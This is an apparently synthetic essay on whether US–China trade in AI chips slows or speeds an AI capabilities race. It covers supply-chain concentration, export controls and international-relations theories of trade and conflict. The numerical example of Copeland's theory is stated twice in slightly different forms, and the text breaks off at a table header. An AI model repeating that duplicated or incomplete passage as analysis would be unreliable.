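# Does US–China trade in AI chips slow or speed the race for AI capabilities?

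## Who depends on whom in AI chips, and how a race would be measured

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each buys things it needs for this from the other. Chinese AI companies want processors designed by the American firm Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers want machines and software that few firms outside the United States and its allies can supply. American manufacturers need minerals that China refines, and Nvidia has earned tens of billions of dollars from Chinese customers. Both governments have used these ties against each other. The United States limits chip sales through export controls, which forbid selling an item abroad or require a government licence to do so, and China requires licences to export some minerals.

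Scholars disagree about whether trade in AI chips slows or speeds the race. Some argue that countries that profit from trading with each other have more to lose from a break and so act more carefully. Others argue that dependence makes the buyer anxious and gives the seller leverage, so both hurry to do without each other. Testing either view requires knowing who depends on whom for what, how heavily, and what would count as racing.

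An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. These models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which a chip with many small cores working in parallel does far more efficiently than an ordinary processor. The processing power available to a developer is usually called "compute". Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled about every 1.43 years. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind quickly, even if it keeps the chips it has.

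### From design software to data centre

No country can make an advanced AI chip alone. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated supply is at each production step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the squares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu compiled the figures below in July 2026, mostly from market shares for 2024 and 2025.

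| Step or material | Who controls it | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | – |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
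| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud data centres | Three large operators | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

The first step in making a chip such as Nvidia's H200 is designing it with software. Engineers describe what the circuits should do, and design programs turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors and check it for errors. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the suppliers that matter and calls the business overwhelmingly American. This is the least concentrated step in making the chip, and other companies hold about a quarter of the market.

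Nvidia is harder to replace than its design tools. AMD and Broadcom also design AI chips (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026), and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, though not by enough to shift the market. Most AI developers already write for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, so switching to another maker's chips means reworking code. This competition hardly helps Chinese buyers anyway, because AMD, Broadcom and Intel are also American companies subject to US export law.

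A lithography machine then projects the layout as light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer features need light of a shorter wavelength. The finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. ASML depends on two German companies, Trumpf for light sources and Zeiss for optics, and the coating and other specialty chemicals come from Japan. EUV lithography is probably the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. Pham and Scholten cite credible assessments that China will have no working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and they attribute the delay to decades of accumulated know-how that no amount of state money can buy at once.

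TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, runs the machines and makes the chip. Akimitsu takes the 92% figure for Taiwan from a study published in 2021. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have been building plants in the United States since then, so the current share may be somewhat lower. A rival factory would need ASML's machines, the chemicals and the design software at the same time, along with staff who know how to get a high proportion of working chips out of each wafer.

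A processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking several memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make essentially all of it. High-bandwidth memory matters more with each generation of chips because memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

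The processor and memory then go to a packaging plant, which joins them into one unit. Packaging used to be a cheap last step. It now determines how fast the parts exchange data, how much power they draw and how many units work, since one fault can ruin several expensive components. TSMC does about 90% of this too, so a buyer who wanted to avoid TSMC would have to replace it in both fabrication and packaging. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build servers around the packaged chips, and the servers go to data centres, where the market is much more open. China's strengths are near this end of the chain, in assembly, testing, electronics manufacturing and cloud services, and also in fabricating older kinds of chip.

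US leverage over China depends partly on other countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that US design and cloud firms rely on Asia for fabrication, memory and assembly. Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip, but to keep chipmaking machines out of China it has had to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt parallel restrictions.

### What the United States and its allies need from China

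China's position comes more from refining than from mining. It mines 69% of the world's rare earths and processes 90% of them. These metals go into strong permanent magnets for motors and wind turbines, so a magnet maker elsewhere is likely to start from metal processed in China, even if the ore came from another country. Gallium goes into specialised components that handle power, radio and optical signals. It has no deposits of its own, so refiners recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Akimitsu traces China's 99% share to the closure of the last producers elsewhere.

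These materials make up a small share of the cost of the products they go into, so losing the supply is a bigger threat to manufacturers than a higher price. Akimitsu explains why with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the price of an input, $x$ the quantity in one unit of a product, and $C$ the cost of making that unit. The input's share of the cost is $\theta = px/C$, and a 1% rise in $p$ raises $C$ by $\theta$ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a component's cost, doubling its price would add only about a tenth of one per cent. But if the gallium didn't arrive, the manufacturer couldn't make the component at all.

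The index measures how concentrated supply is today, but not how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium (9,804) and EUV lithography (10,000) therefore score nearly the same, although their monopolies have different causes. ASML's rests on knowledge that no competitor has managed to reproduce. Gallium refining is concentrated because of choices about where to build capacity, and Akimitsu's comparison of mineral reserves with refining supports the view that industrial policy can change this, since geology did not create it. China's control of minerals looks strong in the short run, but over a decade it will probably be weaker than American and allied control of chipmaking.

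China also matters as a customer, though less than it did. In *Segment Information*, a table in its annual accounts, Nvidia sorted its revenue by where its customers have their headquarters:

| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
| To January 2025 | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
| To January 2026 | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9% |

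(Some of these chips may have gone to data centres outside China, since a customer's headquarters and the delivery address can differ.)

China's share of Nvidia's revenue appears to have fallen further in the latest quarter. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. The 2% leaves out anything else Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, so it is not strictly comparable with the annual shares. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it would last.

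Pham and Scholten warn that American technology firms shut out of China would lose the revenue that pays for their research. This is hard to believe of Nvidia in late 2026, because its total revenue rose 103% in a year while China's share of it shrank. The warning may hold better for firms without comparable growth outside China.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish a country's sensitivity to a change abroad, such as a supply cut-off, from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much the change hurts the country before it alters its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt.

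Suppose a Chinese AI company has ordered H200s for a training run next spring and the shipments stop. Sensitivity is the immediate disruption, in this case a delay of some months. The company then buys Ascend chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, and its engineers find ways to train with less compute. Vulnerability is the disadvantage that remains a year or two later, after these adjustments. It could be modest for finished chips. But Huawei needs advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory to make the Ascend, so part of the dependence moves up the supply chain, to steps where substitution takes far longer. If China has no EUV machine before 2030, it will stay vulnerable there for years.

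On the US side, the loss of licensed Chinese sales costs Nvidia about 2% of its revenue. Demand is strong enough that the company can probably use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers, so it is slightly sensitive to the loss and hardly vulnerable. A maker of gallium components is hit harder at first, because its production may stop, but its outlook improves once refineries open in other countries.

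In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) say dependence leaves a country open to this kind of harm when the good is essential, with few substitutes, and its supply is concentrated enough for an adversary to interrupt. Their example is nitrates in the First World War. Germany needed them for explosives, Chile was the world's main supplier, and the British navy stood between the two. Adaptation also matters, since German industry went on to make nitrogen compounds from the air and the country fought for four years. Ding and Dafoe count integrated circuits since 1980 among the goods that meet both conditions.

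A supplier is a chokepoint if its buyers cannot replace it quickly and the government that controls it can cut them off. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the deliberate use of such positions "weaponised interdependence". The buyer's vulnerability gives the supplier's government leverage, but it is also the buyer's strongest reason to find another source, so the leverage tends to weaken as it is used.

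### Effort, capability and cooperation

People who say that trade slows or speeds the AI race often mean different things. Here, a capabilities race is a contest in which each side speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get ahead. Three outcomes need to be considered separately.

Effort is how much a country's government and companies spend, how tight their deadlines are, and how willing they are to skip safety work to save time. Capability is the compute and AI model performance that this effort produces. Cooperation is the willingness of the two governments, and of their companies and scientists, to share safety research or accept common limits.

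An export control can raise a country's effort in the AI race while lowering its capability. Suppose a country spends 100 a year on compute at a price of 1 per unit, which buys 100 units. An export control then forces it to use inferior chips, which doubles the cost of each unit, and its alarmed government raises spending to 150. The country now gets 75 units. Its capability has fallen by a quarter and its effort has risen by half, so the control slowed the race by one measure and sped it up by the other. If the control multiplies the unit cost by $k$ and the response multiplies spending by $m$, capability changes by a factor of $m/k$. The control holds the rival back as long as $m$ is less than $k$. But extra spending on domestic factories can lower $k$ over the years, and the early loss of capability may then shrink or even reverse.

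Pham and Scholten write that controls on chipmaking tools deny China advanced technology and give the West more time, but have also helped to make self-sufficiency in chips and AI a central part of China's latest five-year plan. They judge that the second effect outweighs the first in the long run. Their judgement concerns deterring a war over Taiwan, and they concede that it assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. An analyst who expects the critical period to be the next two or three years could accept all their facts and still prefer the controls.

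Capability is the easiest of the three to quantify, but it needs more than one measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the performance of chips available to unrestricted buyers with that of chips available to buyers in controlled countries. They put the per-chip gap at 23.6 times under the earlier US rules and 3.54 times after a recent loosening. A buyer can make up part of this gap by running more of the weaker chips, which takes more electricity and equipment, and a licence to buy better chips adds no compute until they arrive. Total compute therefore has to be measured separately. Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, against 74% for the United States.

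The evidence that matters for effort is a change in behaviour after a change in trade. Trade is dampening the race if Chinese companies go back to Nvidia when licences open and Beijing lets its own chip programmes slow down, or if a laboratory in either country takes an extra month for safety tests and nobody objects that the rival will use the month. Signs of intensification would include new state funds after a cut-off, earlier target dates, orders to buy domestic chips whatever their quality, and officials dropping a safety rule and naming the other country as the reason. There is already some evidence of the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration, among other critics of AI regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors.

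Rising spending alone is weak evidence of a race. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026, but ordinary commercial demand could explain much of that growth without any fear of China. Measuring the effect of a change in trade rules requires comparing what a government or company spent with what it would have spent under the old rules, and nobody can observe that second amount directly.

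Cooperation is easier to observe. Joint safety research, working channels for reporting accidents, and limits that each side can verify would all count as signs that the race is slowing. If a government cancelled safety talks in response to a new chip rule, that would be unusually clear evidence that the race is speeding up.

Whether a change in the capability gap speeds or slows the race depends on how the two sides respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series urged the United States to compete hard, argued that a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. If so, export controls that widen the gap could eventually lead the United States to slow down. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would let itself be overtaken without resorting to war, and that Washington would use its lead for safety, in which they say the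 present administration has shown little interest. They expect a race to undermine safety work by leaving less time for research, diverting money from it, and increasing secrecy, which makes joint work harder.

### The dispute over whether China is racing

All this assumes that the United States and China are both racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some scholars doubt that both are. In the United States, the race is discussed openly. Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level general AI first.

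Rendall and colleagues find no matching campaign in China, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain from it. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips as powerful as the H200.

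The evidence on China's side is mostly a lack of statements, which is also what we would see if China had a secret programme. It also concerns only the goal of building superintelligence. China clearly competes in AI more broadly. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American ones released 68. Self-sufficiency in chips is official Chinese policy, but a government can want its own chips for commercial or military reasons, or because a foreign supplier has cut it off before, without any plan to build superintelligence.

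What to ask about trade depends on whether China is already racing. If it is, the question is whether access to American chips reduces its effort by more than it adds to its capability. If it isn't, there is no Chinese race for trade to slow, and the danger is provoking one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

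## What theories of trade and conflict predict

Writers on international relations have argued since at least the 1850s about whether trade keeps rival countries at peace. Most of them wanted to explain war. Their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to AI, because two countries can race for years without fighting or breaking off trade.

### The commercial peace

The commercial peace is the theory that trade makes conflict between the trading states less likely. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, credits Richard Cobden with popularising it in the 1850s and Norman Angell with restating it just before the First World War. Angell argued that war had become unprofitable, not impossible, because a modern country that attacked its trading partners would destroy commerce it depended on. In the 1980s Richard Rosecrance added that a "trading state" could do better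 by developing its economy and selling to the world than by seizing land.

The theory centers on the opportunity cost of war, the consumption a country would lose by going from peace to war, including lost trade. Suppose a country would gain something it values at $G$ from a war, but lose $W$ through deaths and destruction, as well as trade worth $T$. It attacks only if $G > W + T$. Trade therefore prevents a war when $G$ is between $W$ and $W + T$, but not when $G$ is larger than $W + T$.

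An AI race doesn't fit this formula well. War usually stops trade between the two sides, but a Chinese company that wants to train a bigger model has a reason to buy more American chips. China loses no trade by racing unless the United States makes access to chips conditional on restraint. Trade should still lower effort in the race indirectly. If it makes war less likely, each government has less reason to fear how the other would use advanced AI. Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia also have less reason to pay for the development of Chinese chips. These effects would be weak, though, for a leader who expects superintelligence to settle the contest between the two countries for good, because that expectation amounts to a very large $G$.

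Trade may also keep the peace by letting governments show resolve without using force. Governments have reasons to exaggerate how much they care about a dispute, so their rivals discount threats that require no sacrifice. A government that gives up profitable exports accepts an economic loss that a bluffer would rather avoid, and the other side can learn that the threat is serious before anyone mobilises an army. In this theory, trade disputes partly replace military crises, so frequent export bans between two countries at peace are not evidence against it.

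Chip bans are an awkward way for the United States to signal resolve. A ban now costs Nvidia too small a share of its revenue to show much resolve. It also deprives China of compute, so Beijing can't easily tell whether Washington means to send a message or to hold China back.

Firms that profit from trade give governments another reason to avoid conflict, because they lobby against measures that would lose them customers. Copeland mentions this among the secondary arguments that trade promotes peace, and considers it too weak to discuss at length. It may be stronger for chips, where a few large companies have a great deal at stake. But Nvidia earns more when laboratories in both countries try to outdo each other, provided neither government stops the shipments, so its lobbying could improve relations while increasing both sides' AI capabilities. Huawei, by contrast, gains customers when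 Nvidia can't sell in China.

### The realist reply

Realists start from the fact that no higher authority can enforce trade agreements between states or protect a country that loses access to something vital. Kenneth Waltz, whom Copeland quotes, argued that states in this position try "to control what they depend on or to lessen the extent of their dependency". For China's chip supply, control would mean taking Taiwan, and lessening the dependency means building a domestic industry, which is itself a way of competing in the AI race. Barry Buzan and Robert Gilpin thought that open trade relies on a dominant country to sustain it, and that other countries scramble for secure supplies once that country declines.

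The economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1945 how a government can turn uneven dependence into power. In the passage Ding and Dafoe quote, he defined a country's dependence as the part of its well-being that its trading partners could take away. The classic case was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of eastern Europe. Suppose that if trade stopped, one of these countries would have lost 10 units of well-being and Germany 2. Germany could have demanded a concession worth up to 10 units by threatening to stop trading, and its partner could have made no comparable threat.

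*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) finds similar reasoning behind Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Union got about 40% of its natural gas from Russia, so Vladimir Putin had reason to expect a mild response. The response was much harsher than he expected, so even a large imbalance doesn't guarantee that the dependent side will give in.

For chips, Hirschman's argument implies that the United States might pressure China, and Waltz's implies that China might rush to escape that pressure. One could easily lead to the other.

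Realists also care about what a buyer does with its purchases. Copeland notes that trade improves a country's technology and so the military power it can sustain. An open trade policy may therefore help a rival catch up. A realist in Washington could accept that chip sales make China less anxious but still oppose them, believing that the extra compute would make China more dangerous overall.

Dependence alone can't explain when conflict breaks out, however. Copeland points out that trade among the European powers had been high for thirty years before they went to war in 1914. Germany and Japan depended more on other countries in the 1920s, when they were not seeking war, than in the late 1930s, when they were. Chinese industrial policy is a better example for the realists. China published *Made in China 2025*, a plan for ten strategic industries, in 2015, three years before the United States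 briefly cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers. So China's drive for self-reliance began before the cut-offs, though dependence alone doesn't explain why it later grew stronger.

### Trade expectations

In Copeland's own theory, a country's dependence on trade includes both the gains it would lose if the trade ended and what it would have to pay to adjust its economy. Heavy dependence restrains a country whose leaders expect to keep their access. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence gives them a reason to act while they still can.

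Copeland's theory, which focuses on expectations of future trade, explains some cases that the older theories don't explain well. Germany traded heavily in 1913, but in his account its leaders expected other countries to shut it out of markets and raw materials. The Soviet Union traded little with the United States in the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but became more cooperative each time American leaders signalled that trade would soon grow.

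Invented numbers make the condition precise. Suppose secure access to American chips is worth 10 to China, a cut-off after it has come to rely on them would cost it 20, and self-reliance from the start would yield 1. (Copeland's states choose between trade and war. Self-reliance takes the place of war here because it matters more for an AI race.) If $p$ is the chance that access continues, relying on imports is worth on average

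$$10p - 20(1 - p) = 30p - 20.$$

Suppose China gains 10 from importing US chips if access continues, loses 20 if it is cut off, and gains 1 from relying on its own chips. If $p$ is the probability of continued access, the expected value of relying on imports is $10p - 20(1 - p)$, which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above 0.7. At $p = 0.6$, it is −2, so China does better on its own even though access is more likely than not to continue. In general, if China gains $B$ from access, loses $C$ from a cut-off and gains $S$ from self-reliance, the threshold is $(S + C)/(B + C)$.

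Governments can usually do both. China could keep importing and also spend 3 on domestic chipmaking, which might reduce its loss in a cut-off from 20 to 5. That mixed policy is worth $10p - 5(1 - p) - 3$, or $15p - 8$.

| Chance that access continues | Imports only | Imports plus domestic chips | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
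| 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The mixed policy is best when the chance is between 0.6 and 0.8. In that range, China keeps buying American chips while working harder on its own, so substantial sales would be poor evidence that trade is slowing the race.

The result also depends on how far ahead a government looks. If the risk of a cut-off is only 5% a year, the chance of getting through seven years without one is $0.95^7$, or just under 70%. Building a chip industry takes years, so planners in Beijing have to consider periods of about that length and guess at the policies of future American presidents. A president can raise Chinese expectations by promising access but can't bind a successor, which is probably the main practical difficulty with using Copeland's theory to guide policy.

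In August 2022 Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan, China's main source of advanced chips, and argued that Chinese officials might decide to seize the island if they came to expect a chip cut-off, much as the American oil embargo of 1941 pushed Japan towards war. Copeland urged the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, though not necessarily the Dutch machines for making them. That October the administration instead restricted both advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China did not invade, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because China could still buy most kinds of chip and Copeland had predicted a higher risk of war, not a certain one. It does suggest that a country that depends on imported chips and doubts its access to them may put a lot of effort into building factories long before it seriously considers war.

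The theory has two other weaknesses. First, its focus on expectations is arguably not new, since the commercial peace already depended on countries weighing the future trade they would lose by fighting. Copeland's more original claim is that bad enough expectations turn dependence into a motive for aggression. Second, expectations are hard to observe. A historian who already knows that Germany attacked can probably find documents in which its leaders worried about markets, but it is harder to say how worried they would have had to be to attack.

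### Weaponised interdependence

Copeland focuses on how likely a dependent country thinks a cut-off is. In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", Farrell and Newman explain what makes a cut-off possible, starting with the shape of economic networks.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that companies looking for efficiency tend to create networks in which a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. New participants prefer to connect to nodes that are already well connected. Many services become more useful as more people use them, and the operators of central nodes learn more from the traffic they handle. Hubs are hard to displace because a competitor must offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at the same time.

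SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, became a hub without anyone planning it. American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared having to depend on a rival system owned by a New York bank. About 500 firms used it in 1977 and some 11,000 financial institutions in 2016. By then, nearly every large bank depended on it to reach the others.

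Keohane and Nye, who introduced the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability, expected such imbalances to fade as other hubs developed. Farrell and Newman think the imbalances persist, at least in the short to medium term. Most hubs are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States. A government with power over a hub can use that power in two ways.

Farrell and Newman call surveillance through a hub the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. Because so much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and cables, the US National Security Agency could collect foreigners' communications on a scale that no ally could match. Farrell and Newman call exclusion from a hub the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it threatened to penalize foreign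 companies, even those with no presence in the United States. The threat worked because those companies needed the American financial system.

A government can use a hub for surveillance or to shut other countries out only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. For the internet, the United States fully met the first condition but only partly met the second, because it had agencies and laws for surveillance but none that could oblige its internet companies to shut another country out. In finance, the US Treasury has an office that specialises in sanctions. The European Union had no equivalent and struggled to use SWIFT, even though SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium.

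### Whether AI chips meet the conditions

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, tested how well the theory fits chips. They divided the industry into separate networks for design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips, and measured each country's position by adding up its ties with all the others:

$$S_i = \sum_j x_{ij}$$

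Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of trade between countries $i$ and $j$ or, for design, the number of times one country's semiconductor patents cite the other's.

The United States looked weak in assembled chips, taking part in only 13% of world trade by value in 2019, against 53% for China. (These shares overlap, since each sale counts for both the buyer and the seller.) But it looked strong in design. Foreign companies cited American patents almost three times as often as those of Japan, which came second, and China was marginal. Patent citations miss trade secrets and software, so Beaumier and Cartwright also looked at the industry's leading firms and found the same pattern.

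In 2019 the United States forbade American companies to supply Huawei without a licence, but Huawei kept buying chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used the foreign direct product rule to extend the ban to foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or technology. Taiwanese and South Korean factories then had to choose between Huawei and their American tools, and they gave up Huawei. Huawei's chairman put the cost to the company at about $30 billion a year. Beaumier and Cartwright call this cross-network weaponisation, because the United States used its central position in chip design to create a chokepoint in manufacturing, where it had none.

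Chips therefore meet both conditions for the chokepoint effect, as long as foreign manufacturers need American technology more than they need Chinese customers. Chips fit the panopticon effect less well. Banks send a message through SWIFT for every payment, but a chip crosses the border once, and the exporting government may learn little about it after that. A company that rents out chips in its own data centre can learn much more about how they are used.

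A high market share isn't enough to create a chokepoint. During a diplomatic dispute in 2019, Japan made South Korean chipmakers wait for individual licences to import three chemicals, of which Japanese firms made 70% to 90% of the supply. South Korea bought more from China and Belgium and expanded its own production, and some Japanese firms moved production abroad to get around their own government's rules. By 2021 South Korean chip exports were almost back to their 2018 level. This case probably differs from Huawei's largely because of how hard the goods are to make. Purifying hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, is difficult, but South Korea could learn to do it within a couple of years.

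Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), warns that commentators now call almost any use of economic pressure "weaponised", whether or not it involves a network. Chips are a borderline case. Nvidia's CUDA software resembles SWIFT because each developer who writes for it adds to what others can use, but ASML's machines are just as useful to a factory whether or not other factories use them.

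The Chinese state may find it easier to stop depending on Nvidia's CUDA software than on ASML's machines. Breaking ASML's monopoly requires reproducing the company's knowledge. Leaving CUDA requires many developers to switch together, which a government is unusually well placed to arrange if it can order its companies to buy domestic chips.

### Retaliation and replacement

Farrell and Newman expected in 2019 that other countries would respond to the threat of being cut off from a network. A country stays in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the fear of being cut off adds to the drawbacks. They noted that the American action against ZTE appeared to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. Putin made the same point about sanctions in 2014, when he said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

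In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States now faces the methods it once used on others, with China's hold on rare earths as their main example. The US government had moderated its own threats to persuade China and other adversaries not to cripple parts of the US economy. Farrell and Newman also think the Trump administration is weakening the second condition of their theory by depleting the staff and agencies that analyse these dependencies.

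If both sides hold chokepoints, each might refrain from using its own for fear of the other's. The result would resemble a commercial peace, but one based more on threats than on profits. Farrell and Newman are less hopeful, because they expect haphazard use of chokepoints to make miscalculation more likely. Mutual fear also gives both sides a reason to invest in replacements, and the side that finishes first would have little left to fear. Such a truce may therefore limit cut-offs without reducing how hard the two sides compete.

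Drezner doubts that chokepoints achieve as much as the governments that control them hope. Controlling one makes coercion much easier to attempt, because a government no longer needs many allies or has to worry that a third country will rescue the target. But sanctions still depend on clear demands and on neither side expecting another conflict soon, since a government that expects more disputes will be reluctant to give in now. Drezner cites American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela, which produced no concessions.

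This criticism applies more to some uses of chip controls than to others. If Washington wants Beijing to change a policy, controls are unlikely to work, since both sides clearly expect more conflict. If it only wants China to have less compute, a control can succeed without any concession from Beijing. But such a control gives China no way to regain access by behaving differently, so Copeland's theory predicts that it will do more to provoke self-reliance than a threat with clear terms would.

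Drezner adds that using a chokepoint can destroy it. His example is China's decision to withhold rare earths from Japan in 2010, which he says weakened China's leverage in the long run. But buyers mostly failed to act on that warning, and fifteen years later China still dominated rare-earth processing and could use it against the United States.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that a company buying from the cheapest supplier spends less on protection against a loss of supply than its country needs, because the company doesn't bear the full cost of that loss to the country. Countries targeted through a chokepoint replace the supplier if their governments are willing to pay the difference for many years. China's government has been willing to do so for chips, which makes the objection to American controls stronger than the history of rare earths would suggest. But advanced chips are much harder to make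 than refined metals.

Timing matters as much as technical difficulty. According to *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell, 2025), many officials in the Biden administration believed that AI as capable as people might be close, that the first country to build it would probably win, and that chip controls were the best way to delay China. On this view, if such AI could then improve itself, the eventual loss of leverage over chips would hardly matter. Farrell was sceptical of this reasoning because he didn't think such AI was near. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens this objection. He also argued that future technologies are harder to control than officials suppose, and that objection doesn't depend on when such AI arrives.

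### Why chips differ from ordinary goods

Most of these theories treat trade as a single quantity, as if a billion dollars of shirts and a billion dollars of AI chips tied two countries together in the same way. Ding and Dafoe offer a way to distinguish them. They rate how strategic a good is by a product:

$$\text{strategic level} = \text{importance} \times \text{externality} \times \text{nationalisation}$$

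Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that the buyer and seller don't take into account. Nationalisation is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and not its rivals. Because the three terms are multiplied together, a good that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns, for example, are important to an army, but nearly any country can make or buy them, so a government needn't worry much about supply. Basic medical research has large externalities, but the benefits spread to everyone.

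Chips score highly on all three terms, and their externalities take several forms. One is dependence, which carries the risk that supply will be cut off. Another is cumulative advantage, because chipmakers need enormous sums for research and learn from each generation how to make the next, so a company that sells more today is likely to make better chips later. Chips also work like infrastructure. They raise productivity in many other industries, so the buyer's country gains much more than the price reflects. Ding and Dafoe consider this last effect the most important for AI, although dependence gets most of the attention.

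These externalities support conflicting policies for the seller's government. Cumulative advantage is a reason to sell, since each sale helps pay for Nvidia's research and takes a customer from Huawei, but the infrastructure effect is a reason to refuse, since the same chip strengthens the whole Chinese economy. Chipmaking tools pose a similar problem. American firms had about half the world market for them when Ding and Dafoe wrote, and if those firms stopped selling to China, European and Japanese competitors could take the orders and spend the money improving their own machines.

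China faces a choice much like Winston Churchill's over whether to run the British navy on oil or coal. Oil made ships faster and gave them a longer range, but Britain had its own coal and would have to import the oil. Nvidia's chips would let Chinese companies train and run better models now, but China would depend on Washington for the supply. Huawei's chips are worse, but their supply is safer. A government has more reason to accept the dependence if it expects AI to transform its economy soon, unless it also fears that the supplier will stop deliveries at the decisive moment.

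AI chips also last for years, while oil is used up. An oil embargo can stop an army once its fuel runs out, but a chip embargo leaves every installed chip running. It puts more pressure on the target only as newer chips become available elsewhere. The target therefore has time to adapt, so a chip embargo is better suited to holding a rival back over several years than to forcing a quick concession. A buyer that fears an embargo can also stock up in advance, so chip imports may rise because trust has fallen.

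The formula implies that governments will treat chips differently from most goods, so evidence about the effects of trade in general may be a poor guide to the effects of trade in chips. It doesn't predict whether governments will race. Ding and Dafoe offer it as a diagnosis and don't claim to have proved that countries do better by following it.

### Predictions for an AI race

The theories differ most clearly on what happens when China's access to chips improves. Suppose Washington reopens sales of a good chip after a long ban. If the commercial peace theory is right, China's domestic chip programmes should lose some urgency. Realists would expect Beijing to keep building its own chips, and perhaps to discourage purchases of American ones, whatever Washington offers. Copeland's theory allows either outcome, depending on whether Beijing believes the opening will last. This makes it more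 plausible than its rivals but harder to refute. A fair test would have to use Chinese officials' statements and plans from before the rules changed to establish what they expected, and only then look at what they did.

The table shows what each theory implies for an AI race. Most entries are inferences, because the theorists wrote mainly about war or coercion.

| Theory | Effort | Capability | Cooperation on safety |
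|---|---|---|---|
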